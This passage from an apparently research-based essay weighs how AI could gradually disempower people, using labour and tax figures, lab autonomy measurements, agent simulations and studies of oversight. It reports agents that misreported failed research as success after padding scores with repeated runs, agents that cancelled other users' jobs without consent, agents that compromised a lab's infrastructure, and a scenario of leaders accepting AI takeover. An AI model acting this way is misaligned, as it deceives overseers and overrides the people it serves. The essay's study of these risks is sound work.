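A falling share isn't always a loss of control, though. When China's economy grew, a Belgian household's share of world income fell, but the household could still do everything it had done before. The share matters when interests conflict, because the two sides are then bidding for the same land or lobbying the same minister. Relative disempowerment is therefore hard to judge from wealth alone. People could live comfortably for generations and not notice how much influence they had lost until they wanted something changed.

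### A state that stops living on wages

An invented country shows how the tax side of the argument would work. At first its national income is 100, with workers earning 60 and owners of capital 40. Then companies run largely by AI double national income, while total wages fall to 20. The government raises its tax on capital and pays workers 40 to replace their lost wages.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
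| Wages | 60 | 20 |
| Tax on wages, at 30% | 18 | 6 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 180 |
| Tax on capital, at 20% and then 30% | 8 | 54 |
| Total tax revenue | 26 | 60 |
| State payments to workers | 0 | 28 |
| Left for public services | 26 | 32 |
| Workers' income after tax and payments | 42 | 42 |
| Owners' income after tax | 32 | 126 |

Nobody is poorer and public services have more money, so nobody here is disempowered in absolute terms. But workers' share of national income has fallen from 42 per cent to 21 per cent, and two-thirds of what they live on now comes from the state.

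Workers' bargaining position has changed even more. Before the change, if a tenth of workers had stopped work for a year, the government would have lost about 7 per cent of its revenue, even ignoring the machines that would have stood idle without them. Afterwards, it would lose 1 per cent. By contrast, if companies earning a quarter of all capital income threatened to move abroad, they would have put about 8 per cent of government revenue at risk before the change, and would put more than 22 per cent at risk afterwards. If a finance minister has to offend one of these groups, it will probably be the workers.

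The minister could also cut the payments from 28 to 20 without losing much revenue. Before the change, a government that made its workers poorer also made itself poorer, but now it would have money to spare. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", which live largely on income such as oil money and so depend less on their citizens.

The workers can still vote the minister out. The numbers show only that the government would have less financial reason to look after them, so they would have to rely more on elections and courts for protection.

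### Were institutions ever on most people's side?

One objection is that the first two premises overstate how much influence people had in the past because their work was needed. Enslaved people in the American South grew the cotton on which the region's economy depended, yet the law gave them almost no rights. Slaveholders held them captive precisely because they needed the labor. British women worked in cotton mills for more than a century before any of them could vote for a member of Parliament.

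Kulveit and colleagues claim only that some mechanisms keep institutions partly in line with what people want, and that AI could weaken these mechanisms. They leave aside whether institutions are just. They add that even the worst regimes relied on people, which limited how far those regimes could go before they collapsed.

That limit is not very reassuring. The Khmer Rouge needed Cambodians to grow rice, yet its rule killed perhaps a fifth or more of the population in under four years. Being needed protects people mainly when they are free to refuse work, as the lashers were. It has often led to worse treatment for people who couldn't refuse.

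The objection therefore weakens the argument without refuting it. Work has been one source of influence, alongside law and the vote, mostly for people who could refuse to work. Those people would lose influence if nobody needed their work. People who never had that choice would lose less, but they could no longer use strikes and boycotts to gain influence in the future.

### Will work run out?

Others doubt the third premise. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything but took time. They expect AI's effects to unfold over decades, and they expect a growing share of people's work to be controlling AI. In that case, employers would still need people, but for different tasks.

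Directing AI would preserve most people's influence only if it needed a great many people and AI couldn't do it. If ten supervisors replace a thousand clerks, each supervisor may have as much leverage as a Rotterdam lasher, but the other 990 people have none unless they find work elsewhere. The firm would also save money by replacing the ten supervisors with AI.

Narayanan (2026) has since updated the argument in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in July. He holds that the comparison with normal technology is sound unless there is a break, such as AI systems beginning to improve themselves. He also argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He may well be right, but Kulveit and colleagues never assumed that the change would be sudden. Slow adoption gives people more time to respond, but it doesn't by itself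 guarantee them a role in the end.

A better reply to their argument is that people can choose what kind of AI to build. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) describe total automation as one direction among several, and think too much research goes into it at the expense of tools that make teams of people more capable. They reject the idea that AI has an inner logic that favours automation, but they attribute the bias towards it partly to economic incentives, much as Kulveit and colleagues do. The disagreement is about whether people can change those incentives, and the history of solar panels suggests that subsidies sometimes can.

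Some critics find the comparison complacent. *AI is Not Normal Technology* attributes the essay's popularity mainly to people wishing it were true, but this doesn't show that the forecast is wrong. The amount of work people have already delegated to agents is better evidence of whether it is.

### Ownership, votes and redistribution

The AI researcher Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that if human wages disappear and AI systems earn none, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems did earn wages, competition among cheap copies might push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything left over.

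Davidson accepts that this would leave wealth in few hands, and he suggests a way for people to avoid depending on yearly payments. The state could use AI taxes to give everyone a sum of money, require them to invest it and let them spend only the returns. In the invented country, workers would need to own about 22 per cent of all capital to earn, after tax, the 28 they now get from the state. The transfer would be large, but once it was complete, no minister could cut the payments in the next budget.

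Jan Kulveit replied to Davidson's post that investments are only as safe as the state that enforces property rights. Davidson pointed out that this is already true today. But today a person who loses their savings can usually earn more, while in a world without wages they would have nothing to fall back on. Another participant noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to buy shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. Others answered that restrictions like these would hold AI systems back at least as much as people, and would concentrate economic power among the people allowed to invest. This seems right, though it doesn't help people without access.

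For most people, voting protects their influence better than ownership does, because everyone gets a vote. Governments in many democracies are afraid to cut pensions, even though pensioners no longer do paid work. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and it has remained one through decades of oil income. So people can keep a good deal of political influence even when the state doesn't rely on their labour for all its income.

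Kulveit and colleagues fear a state that needs almost nobody, and no country has ever had one. Pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day and want pensions to exist when they do. Norway still taxes wages and staffs its hospitals and army with Norwegians. These examples show only that influence can survive when some people don't work or some revenue comes from elsewhere.

Some economists would therefore rather keep people in work than compensate them for losing it. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents, wants to use revenue from AI to create jobs in care, education and public services. He wants this partly because "tighter job markets give workers options" and let them demand better conditions. Nurses can withhold their work by striking, which people who live on a state payment cannot do. But a strike would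 achieve little if the state could replace the nurses with machines whenever it liked.

### Does the danger depend on misaligned AI?

Davidson's main objection is that the convincing versions of the story are really about either misaligned AI, which pursues something other than what the people in charge of it want, or a small group of people gaining extreme power. He doesn't see how the leaders of the main countries and AI companies, perhaps a few dozen people, would lose power if their AI served them faithfully. Truthful AI advisers would warn them if their competition was leading to disaster. He guesses that everyone losing power, with alignment solved, is about ten times less likely than either of the other two dangers, though he calls his notes "very rough".

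Kulveit and Davidson disagree partly about what "aligned" means. Kulveit replied that he has in mind AI that does what its developer wants and settles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. Most people would call that aligned. If "aligned" instead means that AI serves the considered wishes of all humanity, he agrees with Davidson that the problem goes away.

Kulveit and Davidson also disagree about who would give the AI its goals. Kulveit expects a tax office's AI to serve the tax office, and thinks officials at the top of large organisations already follow the organisation's interests more than they set them. He compares these officials to the British monarch. In the thirteenth century, the king had a large say in what customs duties his officers collected and could spend the money. Officers still collect duties in the monarch's name, but the monarch now has almost no say in them.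 Davidson asks why officials wouldn't see a similar loss of influence coming and change the AI's goals.

Another participant objected that English kings did notice they were losing power. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II was deposed. This history supports Kulveit's point that a title can outlast the power behind it, but it also suggests that people with power tend to notice when they are losing it and fight to keep it.

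One of Kulveit's co-authors offered a reason why leaders might not resist an AI takeover. A leader could knowingly accept a deal that keeps them rich and powerful for a century before an AI takes over. If enough rivals took the deal, anyone who refused it would fall behind. This could happen without any misalignment if people care more about their own lifetimes than about what follows.

Davidson also tried to make the best case against his own view. In it, people prefer AI that flatters them, so companies stop offering AI that tells unwelcome truths, and eventually even the companies' own staff have no reliable adviser. He found this "more convincing" than he had expected, but still doubted that market pressure would drive out honest AI so completely.

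If he is right, most people are much more likely to lose control than humanity as a whole. A few owners and officials could still direct the system, so it would remain under human control in a narrow sense, but the outcome for everyone else could be nearly as bad as if nobody were directing it.

Davidson also thinks a gradual process is less urgent than a sudden takeover, because people can watch it and respond as they learn more. That would be a good reason to wait if the process were easy to see and equally easy to reverse at every stage. In the invented country, it gets harder to reverse each year because workers have less to bargain with.

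### What would count as evidence?

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define permanent disempowerment as people permanently losing meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic way to restore it. They note that this could happen while people lived in material comfort. They also say that delegating decisions to AI isn't enough to show disempowerment, because people may keep the right to take the decisions back, and that each step towards disempowerment needs its own evidence.

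| Step | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces people's work | Pay falls well below its usual 60 per cent of the economy | Displaced workers find comparable jobs |
| Those people lose influence | Governments and employers start to ignore them | They fare as well politically as pensioners do |
| The losses spread | Firms that gain from automation weaken the rules on it | Governments tighten the rules despite lobbying |
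| People can't reverse them | Serious attempts to take decisions back fail | An organisation or a country succeeds in doing so |

The measures Kulveit and colleagues propose include AI's share of the economy, counted separately from labour and capital, the proportion of major company decisions made mainly by AI, and the amount of money AI spends unsupervised. They also suggest tracking how complex laws become, as a sign of whether people can still understand them. Laws were getting longer well before AI, so this measure would be hard to interpret. Workers' share of income might also give little warning if wages do rise before they collapse.

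The second step is the most important, and the proposed economic measures don't test it directly. Researchers could check whether councils, employers and members of parliament give less attention than before to towns or trades where AI has replaced many workers. Comparing these with similar towns or trades that still need their workers would help to separate the effect of AI from other causes.

### The missing office jobs

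The best-known recent figures on the first step come from *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a report on office careers. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the nonprofit RAISE US published it in November 2026. RAISE US helps workers adapt to AI, and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*).

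Irwin and Brown report that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. They attribute the gap to employers not hiring people rather than to layoffs.

The 1.5 million is a gap of about 4.5 per cent, and its size depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. The researchers caution that AI may not fully explain it. Interest rates rose, and companies that had overhired during the pandemic cut back. The timing supports their caution, because the Burning Glass Institute's *1 big thing* (2026) dates the start of job losses in the main white-collar industries to late 2022, when ChatGPT had only just appeared. Those industries kept growing while they shed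 jobs, which could reflect either automation or the cutting of unnecessary staff.

Evidence about beginners points more directly to AI. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 per cent among new graduates whose degrees were most exposed to AI. Earnings fell partly because graduates took jobs in lower-paying sectors. Interest rates are a less obvious explanation here because they affect all graduates, but the most exposed degrees may also lead to the industries that over-hired in the pandemic.

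These figures raise a problem for the hope that people will move into directing AI. People usually learn to judge a contract or a set of accounts by first doing simpler ones, so if firms stop hiring beginners, fewer people will be able to check the work of AI in twenty years. But the figures are not evidence that anyone has lost influence over a company or a government, or even that the economy needs fewer people overall, given the 4.4 million new jobs elsewhere.

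### When everyone has their own agent

As one remedy, Kulveit and colleagues propose giving people AI delegates that faithfully represent their interests and can keep up with other AI systems. This would help people who can't bargain through their work, provided the delegates can reach good agreements with one another. *Worse Together*, the study that included the shared delivery cart, tested something close to this in 77 simulated scenarios where several users shared a limited resource. It compared one agent that served all the users with a team of agents, one per user, that could exchange messages.

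The single agent usually did better than the team. When researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs, a single agent for everyone achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result with Claude Opus 5, compared with 30 per cent for the team. In a fully booked clinic, agents had to fit in urgent patients and rebook the people they displaced. When patients there gave the relevant facts over several calls, the single agent succeeded 85 per cent of the time and the team 70 per cent. With shared orders and bookings, the single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the team.

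Some of the failures resemble those seen in human groups. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the proportion of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. In the group orders, requests nearly always reached the agent responsible for ordering, but in many cases it placed the order before it could see them.

Agents built on GPT and Qwen models were less passive. They cancelled or shrank other users' computing jobs without consent, on average about four to seven times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. Someone who looked only at the group's score would conclude that these agents were cooperating better, although they achieved those scores by overriding the people that other agents worked for.

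Simple changes often closed the gap. Three added instructions, including a rule to offer urgent patients only same-day appointments, raised the clinic team's success with Opus 5 from about 70 to 95 per cent across all the clinic scenarios, compared with 84 per cent for the single agent. For the computing budget, teams serving four or eight users also did better than the single agent when a lead agent was told to rank jobs by value. But the fixes were specific to each setting, and somebody had to be in a position to introduce them.

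The users in these simulations were artificial and couldn't step in when things went wrong, as real colleagues or patients might. The scenarios were also designed so that requests would conflict. The study therefore doesn't show that personal agents make people worse off in ordinary life, and it didn't measure whether anyone was losing power over time. It does suggest that giving each person a loyal agent isn't enough, because someone still has to decide whose request comes first. The researchers decided this in the simulations. In a real clinic, whoever runs the booking system would decide, and patients would need some way to influence that person even if nobody needed their work.

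## How much do AI systems already do without people?

Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on AI taking over a large part of people's work and thought. Nobody measures this for society as a whole. The most detailed figures come from AI companies, which count what their own staff and customers do with their models. These companies are probably well ahead of other employers, so their figures are a better guide to where office work may be heading than to how much of it AI does now.

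### Research at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, estimates how often coding agents finish the tasks that researchers give them without anyone stepping in. It groups the tasks by how long a person would need. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

| Time a person would need | Finished unaided, March 2026 | Finished unaided, October 2026 |
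|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents' success also depended heavily on the type of task. Between 1 August and 18 October, they succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

These are shares of the tasks researchers chose to delegate, so they don't mean that agents do 46 per cent of OpenAI's research. The rise since March is also hard to interpret because, as OpenAI warns, researchers may have changed what they delegate. For example, an agent given equal numbers of monitoring and serving-code tasks would succeed on 52 per cent of them at the rates above. If it were instead given three monitoring tasks for every serving-code task, its success rate would rise to about 66 per cent without any improvement in the agent. Models did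 improve a great deal between March and October, so changes in delegation are unlikely to explain the whole rise, but the figures don't separate the two causes.

An earlier report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), shows more clearly what people still do. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set the research priorities and decided which results to pursue. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

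Agents at OpenAI also run for far more hours than its researchers work. In mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human labour. By October the average was 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). But these figures count all the time agents run, whether or not they produce anything useful. Researchers interviewed by OpenAI complained about agents' judgement and about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

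In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic tries to estimate its model Claude's share of all the company's AI research, including work that nobody delegates to Claude. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research group, that runs from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). At level 4 the AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It did none of the work fully autonomously, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), but more than 90 per cent was at least a collaboration between people and Claude.

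To get these figures, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records and had Claude investigate how staff carried them out. A separate copy of Claude then rated each type of task, so Claude was grading its own contribution. The scale's steps may also exaggerate the speed of the change. If many tasks were just below level 4 in February, a modest improvement would have raised them all to level 4 by August. The step from 4 to 5 matters more for human control, and no task had reached level 5.

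METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, independently assessed whether AI assistance was speeding up Anthropic's progress. The Rundown AI reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. But there was no control group, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help rival developers, which may well be a good reason, but the public has to take much of the argument on trust as a result.

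### Can agents make a discovery by themselves?

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test of whether agents can carry out the whole research process, not just tasks that someone else has defined. Epoch AI asked two agents, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent a way of improving a model after its initial training. It compared the results with a technique that human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. The agents had never seen the paper and had no internet access. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips.

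Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching the human method. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain, but its method made training much slower. At comparable running times, and excluding improvements that came from breaking the spirit of the task, it achieved 15 per cent, and even this seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all.

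Both agents nevertheless wrote up their work as a success. When they failed to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs. Scores vary by chance from run to run, so anyone who repeats a useless method often enough will eventually get a good score. The transcripts show that both models recognised this, but Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing and Sol left them out. A person would have had to check every result, which would use up much of the time an unaided agent is supposed to save.

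Newer models, which had probably seen the paper during training, did better but still didn't match the paper. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the published method without acknowledging it. Epoch concluded that agents have trouble both coming up with ideas and carrying them out. The test covers only one discovery. Owen and Bye expect scores to keep rising because recent models did far better than models from a year earlier would have.

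Two other trials had similar results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes case studies in which agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected both results. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models Epoch's everyday work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and the best models scored 65 per cent on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November, including two that had just come out, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees.

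This is compatible with the two companies' figures because they measure different things. OpenAI counts tasks that researchers chose to hand over, and Anthropic's 26 per cent is work that Claude led while a person supervised. Epoch looks for whole pieces of work that someone could use without fixing them. An agent can do most of the hours of work in a project and still need a person for the decision that makes the project worth doing. It is uncertain how long agents will still need people in this way. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure.

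### How long do agents run before someone steps in?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) has the most detailed data on how customers use agents. Much of it comes from Claude Code, a tool for programmers. Researchers measured how long Claude worked in each turn before finishing, asking a question or being interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from less than 25 minutes in late September 2025 to more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

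The growth was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people were gradually trusting the agent with more, and that it could already do more alone than they let it. This is plausible, but running time is a poor measure of independence. A model looks less autonomous if it finishes the same work faster, and more autonomous if it gets stuck.

By default, Claude Code asks permission for each action. New users let it act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions. Among people who had used it for 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for beginners, which suggests they were still paying attention. The most common reason for interrupting was to add missing technical information or correct a mistake.

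So experienced users seem to have changed how they supervise. A beginner who approves every step can stop a bad one by refusing permission, and rarely needs to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something looks wrong. Anthropic concludes that regulators should focus on whether people are in a position to intervene, rather than require approval for every action. Anthropic sells the agent and would benefit from such a rule, but its data fit the recommendation. The data don't show whether users interrupted at the right moments or how many mistakes they missed.

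Claude Code also stops on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. A model that stops when unsure gives people a chance to correct it, but only when it detects its uncertainty. The agents that padded their results in Epoch's test didn't ask whether that was acceptable.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude. About 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved in some way. This figure is an upper limit because Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. People were involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones, where mistakes may be hardest to spot.

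Only 0.8 per cent of the actions seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 in the sample. Anthropic also couldn't see how separate actions fitted together, and several reversible actions can together have an effect that nobody can undo. Nearly half the actions were in software engineering, where people can usually test the result before using it. The figures may be worse in law or medicine, where checking an agent's work can take as much expertise as doing it.

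Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents also shows how little of their work people could read. In August 2026 those agents made more than a billion decisions, according to IT之家. Software checked actions before they happened and blocked roughly one in 47,000. Other software reviewed actions afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, of which about 50 went to a person. People still write the rules for the monitors, as the staff of the Chicago exchange did for its trading halt, but they depend on software to select the transcripts they review.

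### Agents that shop and write letters

Programmers were the first to use agents heavily, but companies now sell agents for everyday errands. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts their users connect. They can also start tasks without being asked. OpenAI launched them for its more expensive subscriptions in September 2026 and opened them to people paying $20 a month on 2 December, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026).

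Meta's competing agent is called Muse. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). That is fast growth, but fewer than 3 in 100 people in the two countries.

Setting up an account may mean very little. Some of those people will have tried Muse once, and others may let it suggest a gift but buy the gift themselves. Kulveit and colleagues proposed tracking how much money AI spends unsupervised, which would be a much better measure. The companies presumably know how many purchases their agents make and how often users confirm them first, but neither figure can be worked out from the number of accounts.

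Even a few of these agents change who is talking to whom. When a tenant's agent writes to a landlord about a broken boiler, it is what Bisconti and colleagues call a poietic agent, because it makes new content that the landlord has to answer. If the landlord has an agent too, the two agents could settle the repair without either person reading the messages. This might suit them both until the agents agreed to something that one of them didn't want.

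### Moltbook

For a few weeks in early 2026, Moltbook seemed to show a society made up entirely of AI agents. It is a Reddit-style forum where agents post, comment and vote, and people are allowed only to watch. It opened in late January. By 2 February it reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups, according to *Let There Be Claws* (2026), and its home page later showed more than 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026). Agents appeared to found religions and plot against humanity, and screenshots of their posts spread widely.

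The membership figure means little. With 2.8 million agents and only 1.5 million posts, more than a million accounts have never started a discussion. The security firm Wiz got into the site's unprotected database and found only about 17,000 human owners behind the first 1.5 million agents, an average of about 88 each. Nothing stopped one person from registering thousands of agents, or from writing a post and passing it off as an agent's.

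*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) treats Moltbook as having no human users in the interaction. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tested that assumption using the timing of posts. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, software that wakes an agent at regular intervals to check for things to do. An agent left alone should therefore post at a fairly steady rhythm, and a person who tells it to post will disturb that rhythm. By this measure, about 15 per cent of the active agents looked autonomous, about 55 per cent looked influenced by people, and the rest were unclear. None of the episodes that had made Moltbook famous began with a clearly autonomous agent.

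Timing is indirect evidence of human involvement. An agent might post irregularly because its other work is irregular, which would make people seem more involved than they were. But an owner could also tell an agent to act like a prophet and then leave it to post on schedule, and the method would count it as autonomous. The percentages are therefore rough, but they are enough to rule out the idea that the famous posts showed what agents do when nobody prompts them.

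The agents also formed less of a society than one might assume from the numbers. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found that the network's overall structure resembled that of a human one, with a few very popular accounts and short chains connecting almost everyone. But more than nine in ten comments got no reply, and about a third of messages were exact copies of others. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* found that agents barely changed what they wrote in response to one another. A later study, *Form Without Function* (2026), takes a similar view.

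Meta bought Moltbook in March. It shows that agents can fill a forum quickly, and that watching such a forum won't reveal who is directing it. It offers little evidence about agents that share a real task. The pricing agents in the simulations responded closely to one another because their profits depended on it.

### How much of the web does AI write?

AI-written text reaches many more people than Moltbook did, but estimates of its volume depend on what counts as AI-written. The marketing firm Graphite, in *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), ran a detector on 65,000 English-language articles from a large public archive of web pages. It counted an article as AI-generated if the detector attributed more than half the text to AI. By that standard, the AI-generated share of new articles rose from almost zero before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 to about half by late 2024,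 then levelled off.

Ahrefs, a company that sells tools for improving search rankings, examined 900,000 new web pages from April 2025. It found some AI-written text on 74 per cent of them, but only 2.5 per cent seemed to be written entirely by AI. The 74 per cent includes pages where a person decided what to say and AI helped with the wording, such as a product description that a shop owner wrote and asked a chatbot to tidy up.

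Both estimates are more than a year old, and both rely on detectors, which can mistake human writing for AI and may miss text from newer models. They also don't measure how many people read each page. Graphite found that people had written about 86 per cent of the articles that appeared in Google's search results, so much of the AI-written half may have had very few readers. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a culture in which AI writes, recommends and reads most of what circulates. On these figures, AI already writes a good deal, but people still seem to write most of what other people find.

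### What AI does to people's opinions

AI could also affect what people think without replacing any writer. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested this in an experiment with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, a chatbot quietly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people.

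This is good news for anyone who fears that a company could secretly change its users' politics. But the covert effect may have been small because people don't often discuss economic policy with a chatbot, in which case it might be larger on everyday subjects such as health or money. Even a one-point shift could decide a close referendum if it held across a whole electorate. The open conversation had a strong effect, and many people changed their minds even though they knew the chatbot was trying to persuade them. They may have had good reason to, since being persuaded by an argument isn't the same as losing control. The experiment measured how far opinions moved, so it can't show whether people were thinking for themselves.

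*Who's in Charge?* (2026) comes closer to that question. It analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude's consumer website from 12 to 19 December 2025, using automated tools to protect users' privacy. It looked for signs that a conversation could lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. For example, Claude might confirm a user's suspicion that other people were conspiring against them, or write a message to a partner that the user sent word for word.

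Severe cases were rare. Severe potential to distort a user's sense of reality, the most common of the three problems, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. About 1 in 300 showed signs of a severely vulnerable user, which made the other problems more likely. By the study's calculation, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort reality and 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user at these rates. Software development made up about 40 per cent of use but carried very little risk. Conversations about relationships and personal life were much riskier.

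The study found signs of actual harm less often than potential harm, and transcripts don't show what users did afterward. Someone who asked Claude whether to leave their husband may have talked to friends before deciding. Claude also classified the transcripts, and the one week in December that the study covered may not be typical.

Most worryingly, the study found that users tended to rate the riskier conversations more highly than others. This gives some support to the scenario Davidson raised against his own view, in which companies stop offering AI that tells unwelcome truths because people prefer to hear something else. But it shows only that the preference exists. Companies decide whether to give in to it, and they can train a model to be less agreeable than its users would like.

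### Delegation and dependence

Almost all of these figures measure how much people use AI, but human control depends more on what people could do if they wanted to stop. A manager who delegates a job to an assistant can take it back when the assistant leaves, unless the manager has come to depend on the assistant, perhaps because nobody else knows how to do the job or because everything around it has changed. Delegation and dependence can look the same from outside until someone tries to take the job back.

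On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It then paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. So the company was able to stop an important part of its research at short notice, despite strong competition.

A second restriction in August slowed work less than the first. OpenAI limited where its researchers could run its new Astra model, which might have been able to carry out dangerous cyberattacks. In the following week, the computing they used for Astra-type models fell by 59 per cent, but they used more for other models, which offset about 85 per cent of the drop. The restriction therefore hardly changed how much training OpenAI did overall. Neither episode tested whether researchers could manage without agents in their daily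 work.

Taking work back from AI agents seems to be getting harder. Several OpenAI teams used to hold regular sessions to help colleagues fix their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as people asked agents instead, and one team stopped holding the sessions. A team could restart them next week, while the people who ran them are still there and remember how things work, but doing so after five years would be much harder.

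OpenAI also asked 101 of its staff what they would hypothetically trade for three months of access to the best agents. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount. This suggests that they find agents very useful, though none of them had to make the trade. It also shows how delegation could turn into dependence. A team of ten that made the trade would have six people left when the three months ended. It could switch off its agents at any time, but the six would then have to do the work of ten, or spend months hiring and training replacements.

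Most people who use a personal agent can still stop easily. They can cancel the subscription and do their own shopping, as they did last year. They can't take back emails the agent has sent, but the same is true of emails they wrote themselves. Stopping would become harder if shops and landlords no longer dealt with people directly because nearly all their customers had agents. Someone who wanted to stop using an agent would then need other people to change as well.

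AI-written text is even harder to take back. A website can stop publishing AI-written articles tomorrow, but nobody can reliably remove the existing ones from the web or from the models trained on them. This is why the persona of Sydney outlasted the chatbot. People can recover the web as it was in 2021 only from archives.

To find out which kind of reliance it has, a company could switch off its agents for a week and record which jobs its staff finished, which took longer and which they couldn't do. Hospitals already hold drills in which staff work on paper as if the computers had failed. A drill costs money and annoys people, but it would directly test whether staff can take work back, which a count of agent hours doesn't. The company would need to repeat it every year or so, because the people who made it possible for a team to pass in 2026 may have left by 2028.

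## How well do people supervise AI systems when asked to?

A company that runs such a drill learns whether its staff could do the work themselves. On ordinary days, their job is to watch the agents and step in when one goes wrong. Psychologists studied this kind of job in power stations, chemical plants and cockpits long before AI agents existed, and found it harder than it sounds.

### Bainbridge's ironies

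*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, gives the classic explanation. She observed that designers often see human operators as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can. Operators are left with the tasks that designers can't automate, including handling many emergencies. Automation therefore removes the easy parts of the job, which gave operators the practice they need for the hard parts.

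An experienced operator who adjusts a chemical process by hand reaches a new setting in a few smooth steps, whereas a novice overshoots and has to correct for it. If a computer runs the process for two years while the experienced operator watches, she may become a novice again. She will then take over only when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual, and she will lack a feel for what the plant has been doing. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get that feel, but an emergency rarely allows time for this.

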